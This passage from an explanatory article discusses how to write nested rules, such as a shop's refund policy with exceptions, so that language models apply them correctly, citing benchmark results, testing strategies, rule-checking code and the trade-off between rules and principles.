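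Chen and colleagues are especially concerned about a model that applies the general rule but silently drops an inner exception. Such a model gives correct answers until a case triggers the exception, so an ordinary sample of cases may not expose the error.

### Three ways to write the refund rule

The refund rule shows what a writer can do about nesting. Suppose the shop wants the first of its two readings, (not old) or (faulty and receipt). A nested sentence can express this with a small change of wording:

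"Refund the order unless it is older than 30 days, except when the item was faulty and the customer has a receipt."

The shop could also list the cases:

1. If the order is at most 30 days old, refund it.
2. If the order is older than 30 days, the item was faulty and the customer has a receipt, refund it.
3. Otherwise, do not refund it.

The third way is to name the intermediate facts:

- An order is "recent" if it is at most 30 days old.
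- An order has a "documented fault" if the item was faulty and the customer has a receipt.
- Refund an order if it is recent or has a documented fault.

All three versions give the same decision in all eight cases. In the list, the second case repeats that the order is older than 30 days, so no order can fit two cases. In NormBench, Chen and colleagues also exclude the exception from the general rule and make it a separate case. The reader then doesn't need to know which clause has priority.

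Even with the facts named, the steps still depend on each other, because someone has to establish whether a fault is documented before deciding on the refund. But no line contains more than one "and" or "or", and a tester can check each line separately. The shop can also reuse "documented fault" in its rules on exchanges without repeating the definition.

Lists of cases work well for short rules but can grow very quickly. Consider a rule with n requirements, each of which a customer can meet in two ways:

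(a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂) and … and (aₙ or bₙ)

With two requirements, the list of ways to qualify has four entries:

(a₁ and a₂) or (a₁ and b₂) or (b₁ and a₂) or (b₁ and b₂)

Each new requirement doubles the list, because every existing entry needs one version with a and one with b. For n requirements, the full list has 2ⁿ entries, or 1,024 for ten requirements, although the original rule is only two levels deep. With named facts, the writer needs ten definitions, such as "requirement 1 is met if a₁ or b₁", and a final line requiring the customer to meet all ten.

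In this example, a list of reasons to refuse would also be short. It would have ten cases: the shop would refuse if a₁ and b₁ were both false, if a₂ and b₂ were both false, and so on. So a writer whose list is getting long should check whether the opposite list is shorter. Some rules are long both ways, and named facts are the better choice for those.

Named facts probably help models as well as people, since models in several experiments did better when they wrote out intermediate results. But these experiments did not compare the same rule written as a nested sentence, a list and named facts. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who added a tree of each law's conditions and exceptions to the prompt and tested two models on legal questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 42.0%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 45.7% to 41.1%. On questions where an exception affected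 the outcome, DeepSeek gained about six points and GPT-4o mini lost about four. Extra structure can therefore make a model less accurate, at least when the prompt also contains the original text.

The structure also has to be right. When Chen and colleagues had a language model draft the trees for NormBench, legally trained reviewers accepted only 40% of a sample without structural changes, and only 25% of the sampled trees with nested exceptions. A company that asks a model to simplify its policy should have someone compare the new version with the original.

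### Ambiguous rules and model errors

The writer has to choose one reading when rewriting a rule. If the shop keeps its original sentence, the assistant may appear to make a mistake when it has only chosen the other reading, in which every refund needs a receipt.

Legal experts disagree about structure too. Before they discussed their differences, the NormBench annotators produced matching trees about 71% of the time. Chen and colleagues marked 8.6% of the material as ambiguous, mostly because it was unclear from the text which of two overlapping clauses had priority. They let models flag ambiguity and published alternative answers for the most important cases. A benchmark that accepts only one reading would count some reasonable answers as errors.

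Before it tests a model, the shop can separate the two problems by asking several employees to apply the rule independently to the same cases. If the employees disagree, the rule needs rewriting. If they agree with one another but not with the model, the model is probably wrong, and its answers can help to identify the error. A model that refuses every order without a receipt but is otherwise correct is probably using the second reading. Inconsistent answers to the same case suggest that the model is applying the rule unreliably.

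A random sample of past orders may not include any on which the two readings differ. If recent orders without a receipt make up 2% of the shop's orders, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none (0.98¹⁰⁰). Eight invented orders, one for each combination of facts, would be a better test.

Translation can make a clear rule ambiguous. Chen and colleagues gave models 500 provisions in Chinese and in official English translations. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in both languages, but it often found different structures for the same provision. In some pairs, the translation turned a condition that clearly belonged to one exception into a separate sentence. A company that operates in several languages should therefore test its policy in each.

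### Testing a rule and putting it in code

The advice with the most experimental support is to test a model at the depth it will face in use. Small models trained on shallow examples usually failed on deeper ones, and current models score lower on IFHierBench and NormBench at greater depth. It is often unclear how much of the decline comes from depth rather than length or the number of requirements, but a shallow test gives too favorable a result either way. A high score on flat instructions is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow nested ones.

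Good evidence also supports testing the combinations of rules that will occur in use. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that GPT-4o failed about half of the two-step questions whose steps it could do separately. An assistant that correctly checks an order's age and recognizes a faulty item could still make mistakes when a customer returns an old, faulty item.

The test should include the harness, because the same harness can help one model and hurt another. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to DeonticBench, put the rules in a file that models could search with ordinary computer commands. With this setup, accuracy on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2 and from 36% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell from 34% to 11% for Qwen3.5-35B. Answers that took more than ten minutes counted as wrong, so slowness may explain part of that drop.

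Whenever a rule is precise enough, a program can apply it. The refund decision needs only one line of code:

refund = (not old) or (faulty and receipt)

The program handles the nesting reliably, and eight tests cover every possible combination of the three facts. The model only has to supply those facts, for example by judging from a customer's message whether the item was faulty. It can still get them wrong, as models often did in the tax calculations.

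This advice follows from how programs work, so it needs no experiment to support it. It applies to code that a person has checked. DeonticBench tests the harder task of writing a new program for every question, and the results are mixed. On baggage fees, o3 scored 37.8% with direct answers, 18.5% when it had to write a program and 90.8% when it also saw example programs. On claims about tax law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 with direct answers and at most 43.9 with a program. Programs at least make some failures visible, because a program that doesn't run gives no answer, while a wrong direct answer looks like any other answer.

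Code can also check a model's output. Mao and Chen cite a 2024 study of developers' prompts in which more than 80% of the output constraints, such as required fields or a maximum length, were objectively verifiable. A program can test these constraints after every response and prompt the model again if the response breaks one. Code can't easily check whether a summary is fair or a reply is polite.

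### Rules and principles

No list of rules covers every situation. Suppose a toaster bought two months ago catches fire and burns the kitchen drawer that held the receipt. A rule that requires a receipt would deny the refund, even though the fault destroyed the receipt. The shop could add an exception for destroyed receipts, but that would nest the rule more deeply, and the next unusual case would need another exception. A principle such as "compensate customers for faulty goods when there is reasonable evidence of purchase" covers this case and many others.

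In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues more broadly against relying on rules alone, predicting that the approach will fail as models become more capable. He worries, among other things, that rules at the same level of authority can conflict, in which case the levels don't determine which rule to follow. But principles conflict too. Mowshowitz says the Spec's five values frequently do, and a model then has to weigh them without a fixed procedure.

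The main objection to principles is that they are harder to verify. Eight cases are enough to test the refund rule completely, but no finite list covers "reasonable evidence". Two sensible employees might disagree about whether a photograph of the burned toaster is enough, so a tester who disagrees with the model can't always call its decision an error. Customers may also learn which stories get the model to approve a refund. If employees disagree about a precise rule, the rule has a defect that the shop can fix, but a principle is meant to leave room for disagreement.

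Examples can make a principle easier to test if some of them are difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Examples with obvious answers would also be weak tests. A shop could use code to decide ordinary refunds and have the model pass unusual ones to an employee. The model would then have to recognize unusual cases, which the shop can test with past cases that its staff agree were unusual.
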